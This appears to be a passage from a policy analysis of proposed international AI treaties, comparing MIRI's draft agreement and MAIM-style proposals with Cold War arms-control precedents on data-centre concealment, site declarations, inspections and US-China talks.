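Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call for "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications", which would rule out even a declared bunker. They propose no wording, so negotiators would have to choose a depth, a size and some exceptions. Negotiators could, for example, ban any AI hall that draws more than 10 MW and has more than five metres of rock above it. That would allow small government bunkers but not a Chinese frontier cluster in an existing mine. Excavation on this scale takes years, so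 a violation would be easier to spot than forbidden software, unless the builders worked inside a busy mine.

SALT II offers precedents for limiting other kinds of protection. It banned relocating fixed launchers and increasing a silo's internal volume by more than 32%. It also restricted spare missiles at launch sites, banned launchers on the seabed and forbade either side to get around the treaty through another state. An AI treaty could similarly limit stockpiles of chips, underwater clusters and data centres abroad. But most of these rules were meant to stop either side from exceeding its weapons quota. The ABM Treaty is a closer precedent for deliberately keeping something vulnerable.

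MIRI's draft would make most forms of protection difficult, although its article on data centres does not mention burial. Sites would have to be open to inspection and perhaps within 12 hours' travel of an international airport, conditions that a ship in mid-ocean or a satellite could hardly meet. States would have to merge their sites if there were too many to monitor. They would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, although MIRI says this is not strictly necessary and might be inconvenient.

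The two proposals also differ in how much disclosure they need. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed planes over each other's territory. MIRI's inspectors would enforce a halt, so they would need to account for nearly every chip. Mazarr could accept declared bunkers, but a full register would conflict with his advice to hide parts of America's AI infrastructure.

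### Binding the companies

Companies own most of the largest data centres, whereas the Soviet Union owned its missile factories and the Pentagon controlled American missiles. Because a treaty binds only states, each government would have to pass laws compelling its companies to comply. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 act that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants.

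Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep large data centres where they are if the sites were monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. MIRI suggests that the American government could take over private property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

A duty that covers only a country's own territory would miss its companies' projects abroad. If a Chinese company rented undeclared servers in Malaysia, and Malaysia had not joined the treaty, China could say that the site was outside its jurisdiction. The treaty would need to cover chips that a country's companies control anywhere, or, like SALT II, forbid members from using other states to get around its terms. Governments would also have to decide who was at fault if a company hid a site from its own government. The fairest test might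 be whether the government investigated once someone told it about the site.

### A list of targets

A state that honestly declares its sites also shows rivals what to bomb. Iran had declared Natanz and Fordow to the IAEA before Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. Within weeks, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Secrecy does not guarantee protection either, since Israel bombed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007.

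How much a declaration helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. In the earlier example, a training run is spread over ten sites, and an attacker must destroy seven to cause a six-month delay. If the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each site without a declaration, it almost certainly knows at least seven, so a declaration adds almost nothing. If the chance is 60% for each site, the attacker has only a 38% chance of knowing at least seven, and a full declaration raises that to 100%. The objection therefore matters little for campuses visible from orbit but a great deal for small or disguised sites.

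The missile treaties avoided most of this danger. START I included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams, but neither side had to say where its submarines were at sea, and a display could cover no more than a tenth of a country's road-mobile launchers. Each side could check the other's total without being able to find every weapon at once. MIRI's draft intentionally has no such limits. Its notes say that consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and that this strengthens deterrence by denial. MIRI and supporters of MAIM both see identifying targets as part of the purpose.

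An owner could accept inspections but use managed access to limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and open only a sample of rooms, chosen by the inspectors. An AI company could similarly cover its screens while inspectors counted racks, which would protect its secrets but not hide the building.

Scher and Thiergart note that a chip's location signals might reveal only its general location, which would keep the building's address secret. A reply within two milliseconds, for instance, would place the chip within 300 km of the server. A rival could then confirm that the chip was still in, say, northern Virginia, without learning which building it was in. They say that making such chips secure enough will take years of work.

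States could also disclose their sites in stages. MIRI suggests they might declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, then those above 10,000 within another 30, but warns that the delay would give cheats time to hide chips. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton proposed a safer method in 2019 for North Korea's nuclear sites. The state would deposit an encrypted list of every site at the start and unlock one entry at a time as talks progressed. It could not alter the list afterwards, so if a rival found a site independently, the state would have to show that the site was already on the list. If 5% of sites were missing from the list and a rival checked 20 at random, it would have a 64% chance of finding a missing one. The real chance would be lower, since a state would leave out the sites that are hardest to find.

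An agreement could also limit attacks on the sites it reveals. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including after their 1999 war. However, both countries have reasons to hold back even without the agreement. Both have nuclear weapons, and a strike on a reactor could spread fallout over the attacker's own people, whereas a strike on a data centre would carry no risk of fallout.

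Article XII of MIRI's draft would let a state use sabotage or force only if it had credible evidence of a violation and, except in an emergency, had tried milder steps first. The state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. Attacking a violator would therefore carry less risk of retaliation than attacking a state that kept the rules.

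The executive council that reviews each attack would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it would act only when both agree, so an attacker could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Surprise inspections would also need the council's unanimous approval, so China could refuse one at a Chinese site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. No state has ever requested such an inspection, though, so even this better rule may go unused.

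If the agreement collapsed, each side would still know where the other's buildings were. SALT II let a country leave with six months' notice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a notice period of 12 months, during which the other members could make sure the departing state was no longer able to build superintelligence, perhaps by removing its chips. A state planning to leave would have little reason to wait for that to happen.

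### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks but are far from an agreement that forbids concealment. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. He wanted a meeting in Shenzhen later that month to take the dialogue further, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). None of the topics officials have described concerns the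 location, burial or concealment of data centres.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect a way to report incidents but no broad agreement on governing AI. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Laws requiring such reports could later help governments collect declarations about data centres. The early stages of MIRI's path to a treaty include secure channels between officials, regular disclosures about powerful AI systems and advance notice of large training runs.

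Cold War agreements came in a similar order. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents, and eight months later they banned concealment. But by 1971 they had been negotiating missile limits for nearly two years, so they had something to verify. The United States and China have announced no negotiations on AI limits.
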